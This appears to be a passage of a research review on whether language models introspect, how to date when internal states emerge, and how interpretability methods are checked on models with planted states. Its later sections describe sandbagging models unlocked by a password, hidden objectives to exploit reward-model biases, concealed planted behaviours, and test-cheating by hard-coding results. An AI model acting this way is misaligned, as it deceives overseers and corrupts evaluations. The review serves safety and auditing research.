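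Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. This could make the concept unusually prominent without outside changes to the model's activations. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model both reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, with few false positives. But when the only answers allowed were an injection or nothing, both models also labelled many gaslight trials as injections.

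The researchers then offered a third option, manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen strongly preferred to report no intervention. A Gemma model that had largely reproduced the original result also failed. We therefore can't take the models' use of the word "injection" literally. The prompts about fine-tuning support this conclusion, because the model in that study also went along with a false account of what the researchers had done.

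The result's implications for self-monitoring are less clear. A model could recognise a gaslight trial from the prompt alone, so failure on those trials may mean that the models handle this kind of question badly. Singh and colleagues also point out that a system might monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, or recognise injections by some telltale sign without any self-monitoring. They conclude only that success on the original task is not evidence of introspection, not that these models lack it.

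The anomaly explanation also needs refining to account for the direction of a disturbance as well as its size. In Opus 4.1, random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors of the same length, and in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they had almost no effect. Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may cover only certain directions, and adds that it must take the context into account, because which activations are normal depends on the prompt.

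### Labels derived from hidden states

In another kind of experiment, a model predicts labels that researchers have computed from its activations. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences about moral and immoral acts, recorded its activations, and gave each sentence one of two labels based on where its activations fell along some direction. They then gave the model examples of labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. They argued that above-chance accuracy showed that the model could monitor its own activations.

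However, a label computed from activations may be predictable from the text. Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. For directions found by a probe for moral violations, they shuffled the moral labels before training. The new direction was equally well defined but had no obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For directions along which the activations varied most, they trained a simple classifier on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The classifier did at least as well as the model when given the same number of examples.

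A second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, labelled how strongly a model favours a fact it has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these labels from only the embeddings of "France" and the false answer, "Rome". On one set of three-way labels for a Gemma model, the classifier scored 57% and the model itself scored 48%. The classifier had many more training examples than the 30 in the model's prompt, so the two scores aren't a fair comparison of ability, but the classifier's score shows that much of the label can be predicted without the model's later activations.

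These controls undermine the original evidence for privileged access, but they do not show that the models lack it. A model might have access to a few meaningful directions and still fail to report an arbitrary one, just as people can report that they are hungry but not which neurons are firing.

### Intentions and deliberate control

Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier activations when nobody mentions introspection. The experimenter asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the model's reply, for example "bread". The experimenter then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations over the original sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

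Injecting a different concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. The answer therefore depended on a specific concept at a specific earlier point, so a general bias is an unlikely explanation. Injection worked best just over halfway through the network, and injecting at the best layer for detecting injected thoughts had no effect. Lindsey infers that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of report.

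The injection may have produced this result without involving a memory of an intention, by making the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" became a more fitting reply. Lindsey's vectors come from the moment just before a model talks about a concept, so they may combine the topic with a plan to mention it. An experimenter could compare them with vectors from passages where the model only reads about bread. If both kinds of vector worked equally well, the model would probably be judging whether the reply fits its context.

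A final experiment tested whether models can control their internal states, rather than report them. Lindsey told models to copy an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the aquarium vector. In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about aquariums, though most models also showed some match when told not to. Promising models a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as telling them to. Mentioning that someone often thinks about aquariums had a weaker effect or none. In Opus 4.1, the match disappeared by the last layer, so the concept was active without affecting the text.

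The citrus experiment with the Jacobian lens gave a similar result, and both show that instructions can change a model's activations without changing what it writes. But Lindsey notes that this may not require introspective awareness, since a model could use the same mechanisms it uses to write about a requested topic. Less capable models also typically showed a larger difference between the two instructions, which does not fit the idea that this ability grows with general capability.

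### The pathway behind the reports

Examining the network can show how an injection leads to a "yes". Macar and colleagues did this with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, as summarised by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They found that late features, which they call gates, produce a "no" by default. Earlier features, called evidence carriers, respond to the injection and suppress the gates. Removing directions linked to refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

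This would explain why the models in both replications favoured "yes" in their middle layers and then "no" at the end. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 and fell sharply in the last few. Training may have taught models to deny having internal states, and these denials may hide information that the models contain. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether the same features are responsible in their model.

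Macar and colleagues also report that base models lack the ability, and Lindsey found that no base model had more correct detections than false positives. So the training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to matter, but this could be because it teaches the model to answer such questions consistently.

The pathway is strong evidence of grounding and internality because it connects the injection to the answer inside the network. It doesn't show whether the model meets the fourth criterion. Features that switch off a default "no" when something unusual happens could be a more elaborate version of the rule Singh and colleagues imagined, in which the model reports an alteration whenever activations exceed some size.

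*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much alternative explanations could account for. The review describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that factors other than introspection can explain much of what looks like introspection. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they identify as AIs, whatever their activations contain. Shiller does not consider the question settled, partly because the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine.

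### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A useful next step would be to combine the gaslight condition with measurements inside the network. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not know whether the signal they found in the middle layers distinguishes an injection from a manipulative prompt. Researchers could record this signal, or the features that Macar and colleagues found, while the concept is equally active for three reasons: an injection, an instruction to dwell on it, and a passage that is naturally about it. They could also ask the model about another model, in a prompt of the same length. If the signal reflects a bias towards "yes", it should be the same whichever model the question is about. If it reflects anomaly detection, it should be strong whenever the concept is out of place and weak for the natural passage.

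Even a signal specific to injections might only respond to some telltale sign of them, so the researchers would then need to intervene, for instance by copying the signal from a run with an injection into a run without one, without copying the concept itself. A narrow trigger would change little besides the answer to the question about injected thoughts, whereas a representation of the model's own state should have wider effects. For example, the model might become less confident in its recent answers, or correct for a tendency to bring up the injected concept. Removing the signal during a real injection should then eliminate these effects, while the steering continues to influence what the model writes about.

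Researchers can run this experiment on open models now. Shiller argues that the burden is on those with access to the Claude models to show that these models are different.

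## Dating when a state appeared

To claim that a model has acquired a state, researchers need an earlier or smaller version that lacks it. For example, researchers found that base models cannot detect injected thoughts, so that ability develops in later training. Researchers usually run the same test on a series of checkpoints, training stages or model sizes and look for the point where the score rises. That point also depends on how they score the test, how often the developers saved the model, and whether the test can detect a weaker version of the state.

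### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models, for instance, got almost nothing right on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA models rose at 68 billion.

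Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the scoring can create such jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its exact-match score is

$$\text{exact match} = p^{10}.$$

If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and token errors are independent, per-token accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98 give scores of 0.11, 0.35 and 0.82, so a steady gain looks like a jump. Answer length also changes when the state seems to appear. To get half of all answers right, a model needs a per-token accuracy of 0.871 for five-token answers and 0.933 for ten-token ones. If per-token accuracy starts at 0.80 and rises by one percentage point every 1,000 training steps, the model gets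 half the five-token answers right at about step 7,100 and half the ten-token ones at about step 13,300.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general form. If $Z_s$ is a continuous score for a model of scale $s$, a pass-or-fail benchmark reports only

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the pass mark. Smooth growth in $Z_s$ can produce a cliff in $A_s$.

Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. On six tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their accuracy was still near chance. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require a model to match a long answer exactly. But these tasks have a threshold too, since a model gets credit only when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other.

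The dispute has since narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on individual examples, and in internal representations during single training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. The safest way to date an internal state is to plot a continuous score before applying any cut-off.

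### Induction heads

The best-studied transition inside language models is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes it more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that these heads form in a short window of training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The window did not match any scheduled change in the training settings, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) places the window at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

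Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite the same study for a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens, and show that the date depends on the training settings. They gave models a sequence of $n$ random tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention a head paid, from each token in the second copy, to the token that had followed it in the first:

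$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1),$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters, saving 30 checkpoints of each, and added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion. Across these models, the number of training updates before the heads formed was roughly

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}},$$

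where each update uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens.

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that a model trained on 16 sequences per update forms the heads after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences per update, it takes about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. The second model therefore forms the heads earlier in updates but later in tokens. We can meaningfully compare dates from two training runs only if we know both the unit and the batch size.

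Model size had no detectable effect on when the heads formed. The 95% interval for a model ten times larger ran from 26% earlier to 33% later. However, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that larger models learned earlier, on average, to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Baherwani and colleagues dated the first correct answer to a single prompt instead of the attention pattern. This difference in method may not explain the disagreement, because size also did not predict when Aoyama and colleagues' models became accurate at recalling repeated tokens. Baherwani and colleagues also included much smaller models, with 14 and 31 million parameters, which may explain some of the disagreement.

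In their models, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is continuous, but it can still make a change look more sudden than it is. If the log-odds of the correct token rise from −6 to −2, its probability goes from 0.2% to 12%, but an equal rise from −2 to 2 takes it from 12% to 88%.

The attention patterns are better evidence of a sudden change. Between the same two checkpoints, some heads went from nearly uniform attention to clear copying patterns. Baherwani and colleagues ran the earlier checkpoint with the later checkpoint's attention patterns in 16 heads, which closed most of the performance gap. They chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the result probably overstates how well the method would work on new prompts. Even so, the model already had most of what it needed before it could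 do the task.

### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Dating an attention pattern requires knowing which pattern to look for. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) instead uses crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several checkpoints at once. The paper studies subject-verb agreement in checkpoints of three models with about 1 billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM).

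To find out when a feature mattered, they estimated the effect of removing it. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the correct one. The feature's indirect effect is

$$IE = m_{\text{without feature}} - m_{\text{with feature}},$$

which is positive if the feature was helping. Its relative indirect effect at checkpoint $k$ is its share of the total across checkpoints:

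$$\text{RelIE}_k = \frac{|IE_k|}{\sum_j |IE_j|}.$$

If removing a feature raises $m$ by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 at three checkpoints, the relative effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level until training ended. The features continued to change during that time.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
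|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off at around 33 billion training tokens, but the activations kept changing until 3 trillion. Someone who tested only behaviour would have dated the ability correctly but missed that the model later changed how it did the task.

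The relative effect can mislead when used alone. Effects of 0.01 and 0.09 give the same shares as effects of 0.1 and 0.9. Because the formula ignores signs, a feature that hurts at one checkpoint and helps equally at the next looks evenly shared. Bayazit and colleagues used the standard sparsity penalty, which can make an old but weak feature look new. They trained crosscoders only on the middle layer, so a feature that seems new may have moved there from another layer.

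Comparisons across model sizes are less precise. *Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis at Kennesaw State University, screened 65 tasks in each of eight model families for jumps in accuracy. It then trained linear probes at every layer of 37 models on 27 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

When accuracy jumped sharply, probes tended to decode information about the task at an earlier relative depth, while the layer where it was easiest to decode moved deeper. When accuracy rose smoothly, the amount of decodable information followed it less consistently. The pattern also varied by model family. Families averaged fewer than five models, so a jump may be based on only two neighbouring models, which can differ in training as well as size.

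### Choices that move the date

The choice of threshold can reverse a trend. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the share of answers that Heidari and colleagues rated as showing any awareness of a test rose with later training. But the share rated as showing explicit awareness (at least 2 out of 3) fell from 0.53% in the base version (about 16 of 3,000 answers) to 0.13% in the reasoning version (about 4). These counts are too small to show a real decline, but they don't support the idea that later training introduced explicit remarks about tests. The reasoning version also wrote out its reasoning, which may have given it more chances to mention a test.

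Different measures can also show a state developing differently over training. Heidari and colleagues found that steering the 7-billion-parameter model towards "test" had a larger effect at each successive training stage. In the larger model, the effect was greatest in the base version, shrank after fine-tuning, and partly recovered in the reasoning version.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precise any date can be. The Pythia models have checkpoints at the start of training, at powers of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues took the midpoint between the last failure and the first success as the date, so their later dates can be off by up to 500 steps. The first checkpoint of the original OLMo models came after 4 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues say induction heads had probably formed by then. If so, the checkpoints can show only that the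 heads appeared before the first one.

Refitting the probe at each checkpoint shows when any direction first separates the examples, while a frozen probe shows when its one fixed direction does. If the frozen probe's score jumps when the refitted probe's score was already high, the information was already present and its encoding changed.

The random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and often the order of its training data, can determine whether an ability appears at all. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten training runs at each model size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the repeated sequence, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 and at 410 million parameters. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of about a quarter.

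*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster. A researcher could therefore get either a smooth curve across sizes or a sudden jump by choosing the random seed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes these clusters among the discontinuities that better metrics do not remove.

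Averaging over seeds can hide sudden changes. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 1, at steps 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000, their average rises steadily. Leaving out the runs that never succeed makes an ability seem to appear earlier than it typically does. It is better to record those runs as "later than the last checkpoint", as medical researchers do for patients still alive when a study ends.

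Some transitions depend much less on the seed. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six training configurations with three seeds each and found little variation in when induction heads formed. Most large models have only one run, so it is hard to tell whether a second run would give a similar date.

### Evaluation awareness and the wrong growth curve

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* tested 15 models from four families to arrive at its power law. Each model's score was the distance of the probe's AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. This distance cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law could not continue indefinitely. More seriously, the study used the 400 prompts whose wording alone almost predicts their labels. If larger models represent format or vocabulary more distinctly, their scores will rise even if their awareness of being tested does not.

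Suppose the two groups of prompts have normally distributed probe scores with a standard deviation of one, and their averages differ by $d$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If format accounts for the entire difference, and that difference grows from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.2 in three successively larger models, AUROC rises from 0.61 to 0.71 to 0.80. This would be a real growth curve for sensitivity to format. To check for it, one could run the same probes at every size on ordinary requests in both casual and benchmark formats. If the two formats separate as strongly as the original groups did, and the gap grows in the same way, format could explain the whole trend.

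The trend also depends on which models one includes. The study left out the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous and earlier work had suggested that they had been trained on benchmark data. Its appendix shows that the Qwen models did not follow the power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no sign that Qwen models had memorised this particular benchmark, and tested more sizes within families.

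| Family | Sizes in billions of parameters | Best AUROC of the probe | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.56, 0.49, 0.48, 0.59, 0.62, 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.61, 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.51, 0.52 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the decline in Gemma is unlikely to be due to which prompts were sampled. The decline is good evidence against a universal power law for this probe. But Manek used the same 400 prompts, so neither the decline nor the original rise shows how awareness of tests changes with model size.

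Manek also found that the best layer moved from near the end of the network in small Qwen models to near the start in large ones, and suggested that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly. The result for the 14-billion-parameter model gives a reason to doubt this. Its best probe was at a relative depth of 0.021, the first of 48 layers. Manek recorded activations at the input to each layer, so this probe would have read token embeddings, before attention had combined any words. The probe's direction came from activations at an answer token such as "A" or "B". At that point, these activations depend only on which letter the token is, so the probe reached an AUROC of 0.754 with a direction that could not contain anything about tests.

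### Estimating a change point

Several standard algorithms look for a change in a series of scores. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses one called CUSUM to date when a model starts to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For scores $y_1, \dots, y_T$ with average $\bar y$, one computes

$$S_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (y_i - \bar y)$$

and places the change where $S_k$ is furthest from zero. Take eight checkpoints with AUROCs of 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.70, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. The sum falls to −0.42 at the fourth checkpoint and then returns to zero, so the change lies between the fourth and fifth.

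Now suppose the scores rise steadily, from 0.50 to 0.71 in steps of 0.03. The sum is again furthest from zero at the fourth checkpoint, this time at −0.24, so the algorithm gives the same date even though the scores rose no faster there than elsewhere. A researcher therefore also has to show that a curve with a change point predicts the scores better than a straight line, preferably on checkpoints left out of the fit.

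*The Ignition Index* (2026) applied PELT, an algorithm that can find several changes and adds a penalty for each one, to 19 checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The score it tracked was how steeply probe accuracy rises from layer to layer. PELT placed a change at step 256, with an average score of 39.6 before and 66.0 after. The neighbouring checkpoints were at steps 128 and 512, and the scores before the change already varied between about 40 and 55. Step 256 is therefore an uncertain estimate, and PELT alone does not measure that uncertainty.

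Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to the scores, one each for the initial plateau, the rise and the final plateau, and take the first bend as the onset. Other studies use the steepest point or the first score above a threshold. When the scores rise gradually, these definitions give different dates, so researchers should choose one in advance and report whether the others change the conclusion.

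To estimate the uncertainty in the date, one can resample the prompts many times and repeat the whole analysis for each sample, including training the probe and choosing the layer. The middle 95% of the resulting dates gives an interval, which should extend to the nearest checkpoints on either side. For example, if the interval runs from 3 to 5 billion tokens and the model has checkpoints at 2, 4 and 8 billion, the range to report is 2 to 8 billion. This range accounts for the choice of prompts and the spacing of checkpoints. Estimating the variation between training runs, or between ways of framing a test, requires repeating the analysis on other runs or with other framings.

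### Showing that a state was absent

An onset date is reliable only if there is good evidence that the state was absent before it. To show this, researchers first need to know what score a model without the state would get. In models that read only four tokens at a time, even random attention gives each token an average of 0.25, and the best of many heads will score higher. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a head in these models needed a score above 0.72 to beat chance at the 1% level. For models that read eight and 16 tokens, the thresholds were 0.35 and 0.16. They concluded that induction heads had not formed in any of these models, although some of the raw scores looked high.

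A score that does not differ significantly from chance is weak evidence that the state is absent. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.53 on an early checkpoint with a standard error of 0.03, the true value could be as high as 0.59, so a score of 0.60 on the next checkpoint would be poor evidence that anything new had appeared. Researchers can decide in advance on the smallest score that would indicate the state, and check that the whole confidence interval for the early checkpoint lies below it. They should also show that the same method can detect something else at that checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues found features from early checkpoints generally harder to interpret, so a missing feature there may reflect the limits of the method.

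Tests of behaviour have similar problems. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored at chance on a benchmark about the meanings of words in context, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. The prompt can matter as much as the size. Models became much better at adding large numbers when users asked them to work step by step, and adding one document to the prompt made a Qwen model far more likely to report an injection. Researchers who claim that an earlier model lacked a state should therefore list the prompts they tried and test the later model with the same ones.

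## Checking the methods on models with planted states

If a test finds a state at a later checkpoint but not at an earlier one, it may have missed the state the first time or falsely detected it the second. Researchers can measure how often a method makes each mistake only on models whose state they already know. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a lack of such cases is the main obstacle to detecting deception, because labelling an answer as deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and intends. Researchers therefore create their own cases by training a state into a model, which they then call a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

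### Planting a state

Researchers usually plant a state by fine-tuning. They can train a model on conversations that display a behaviour, on pairs of answers in which the preferred one displays it, or on invented documents that describe it. They can also use such documents to plant a belief or a goal, for instance by stating as fact that models of a certain kind behave in a certain way.

Planting a precise rule gives more detailed ground truth. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy learned a random decision tree that used between one and four of the ten facts in the prompt. The researchers therefore know which facts determine each answer, but not how the network encodes the tree. Knowing the algorithm itself would require constructing the weights from a program,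 which is practical mainly for small networks.

The next step is to check that the planting worked. The behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not when it is absent, or the model may have learned to do the same thing everywhere. Beliefs are harder to verify. Smith and colleagues point out that training on documents only sometimes implants a belief, and that researchers have to test for it just as they would in any other model. If researchers have also trained the model to deny the belief, they need to look for the belief's effects on other behaviour.

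### Blind tests with controls

Some of the models should lack the planted state, and the testers should not know which. Testing unaltered models shows how often a method raises false alarms on ordinary ones. The test should also include models fine-tuned a similar amount for some harmless purpose, because a method could separate the planted models from unaltered ones by detecting fine-tuning of any kind.

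In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed an ability during an evaluation. The other three were benign decoys. A password in the prompt restored the sandbaggers' performance, which showed that they still had the ability. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying probes. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model.

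The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly labeled all three benign models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

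These counts are too small to give useful error rates. Three false alarms out of three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, and one detection out of two is compatible with almost any rate. The first team also gave the decoys odd behaviors meant to cause false alarms, so unaltered models would probably have caused fewer. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 1%, a team would need to test about 300 control models and get no false alarms.

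### Error rates and base rates

Even a method with low error rates can be wrong most of the times it reports a state, if the state is rare. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of others, and that one model in a hundred has the state. Among 10,000 models, 100 have the state and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 575 flagged models, or about 14%, have the state. In general, if a share $\pi$ of models has the state, and the detector catches a share $s$ of these and flags a share $f$ of the rest, the probability that a flagged model has the state is

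$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If one model in five had the state, 80% of the models flagged by the same detector would have it. If one in a hundred had it, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the flagged models to have it. A negative result is much more reliable than a positive one in this example, since only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged models have the state.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a Llama model using hundreds of copies with known planted behaviours, so that a copy with the add-on would describe its own behaviour when asked. On the two sandbagging models from the blind test, 33.0% of responses described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on models with other planted behaviours. One such response roughly doubles the odds that a model sandbags, which would raise a probability of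 1% to about 2%. Asking many times would give a better estimate of how often a model describes sandbagging, but interpreting that rate would require knowing how much it varies among models that don't sandbag.

### A marker for unspoken awareness of tests

Checking a method for detecting evaluation awareness requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model took it for a test, because the same model may recognise one test and miss another. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark apparent tests with a section sign, which provides this label. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that do this, then trained it not to mention tests or the sign in its written reasoning, so that a detector could not read the answer there.

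To check what the sign means, the researchers told the model that it belonged to the fictional family and varied what else they told it. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign.

| Prompts | Nothing further | "Under evaluation" | "In deployment" | "Not under evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
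| User conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

The last column is good evidence that the sign depends on more than the format of the question, since the exam questions did not change. The sign is still an incomplete label. On two sets of agent tasks, it appeared in at most 6.3% of answers even when the prompt said outright that this was an evaluation, so its absence there reveals little. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had written that it was answering a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour (−0.09). The sign is therefore a better label for recognition of exam-like questions than for suspicion of a safety test.

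The best of their ten probes predicted the sign with a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four benchmarks. A probe with this AUROC would detect about 15% of real cases at a false-alarm rate of 5% if its scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. The four directions derived from contrasting prompts, three of them from earlier work, had median AUROCs near chance, and all four scored below 0.5 on user conversations.

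Even 0.661 is probably too high. Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of ten probes and the best of several token positions using the same labels they used to compute the reported scores. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best probe scored 0.850 on BBH, and its median falls to 0.527 when that benchmark is excluded. One of the contrast directions scored 0.931 on BBH but close to or below chance on the other three benchmarks, so researchers who tested only on BBH would have reported it as an excellent detector.

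The same direction worked well for steering. Pushing the model towards "test" along it raised the sign's frequency on harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2%. So a direction that changes a behaviour when used for steering may not detect the corresponding state in ordinary use.

Two other methods did about as well as the probes. The best of 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens had a median of 0.717. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.632. The original model reached 0.580 without that training when the researchers also chose its best readout, so the training added little. The researchers did not test natural language autoencoders. The marker model could provide the ground truth that was missing when those autoencoders were used to read evaluation awareness.

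### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Other tests measure whether an auditor can discover a planted state without knowing what to look for. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictitious academic paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal why.

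To win, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited these biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, and less than 3% of the time without them. Sparse autoencoders did not help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. When the agents could search the pretraining data alone, they often found the fictitious paper almost immediately, and reading activations gave no advantage.

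The source of the winning descriptions is less clear. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the fictitious paper. When given an activation about an odd recipe, it could have mentioned reward-model biases because of what was in its weights, not because of the activation. The source may not matter to an auditor, since the altered model had the knowledge either way, but it does matter for a claim about the state at a particular token. One could test for this by giving the same verbalizer activations from the unaltered model.

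### Reading activations or asking questions

An audit of one model is weak evidence of how well a method would work on others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

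An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another language model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. This is still a black-box method as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) defines the term, because it only supplies tokens and samples the tokens that follow. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, but on the models trained more strongly not to confess, they did worse on average than chat alone. In one case favourable to these tools, sparse autoencoders raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, while the plain-text tool raised it to 15.

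These rates depend on the agent as well as the tool. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected results, sparse autoencoders found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions. A more capable agent might have followed up on those features. The scoring also ignores false alarms, since one correct guess in ten counts as a success. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could score 71% by guessing ten of them at random, though these agents did not have the list.

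Shenoy and colleagues' add-on reached 59% on the same benchmark. They report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report a best result of 58.0%, so the improvement may be very small.

How well questioning works depends on whether the model's answers about itself are true. Zhong and colleagues varied this by training some of their decision-tree models to explain their decisions correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to cite facts that played no part in them. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict others. The table shows the agent's accuracy in percent, with 90% intervals of about plus or minus two points.

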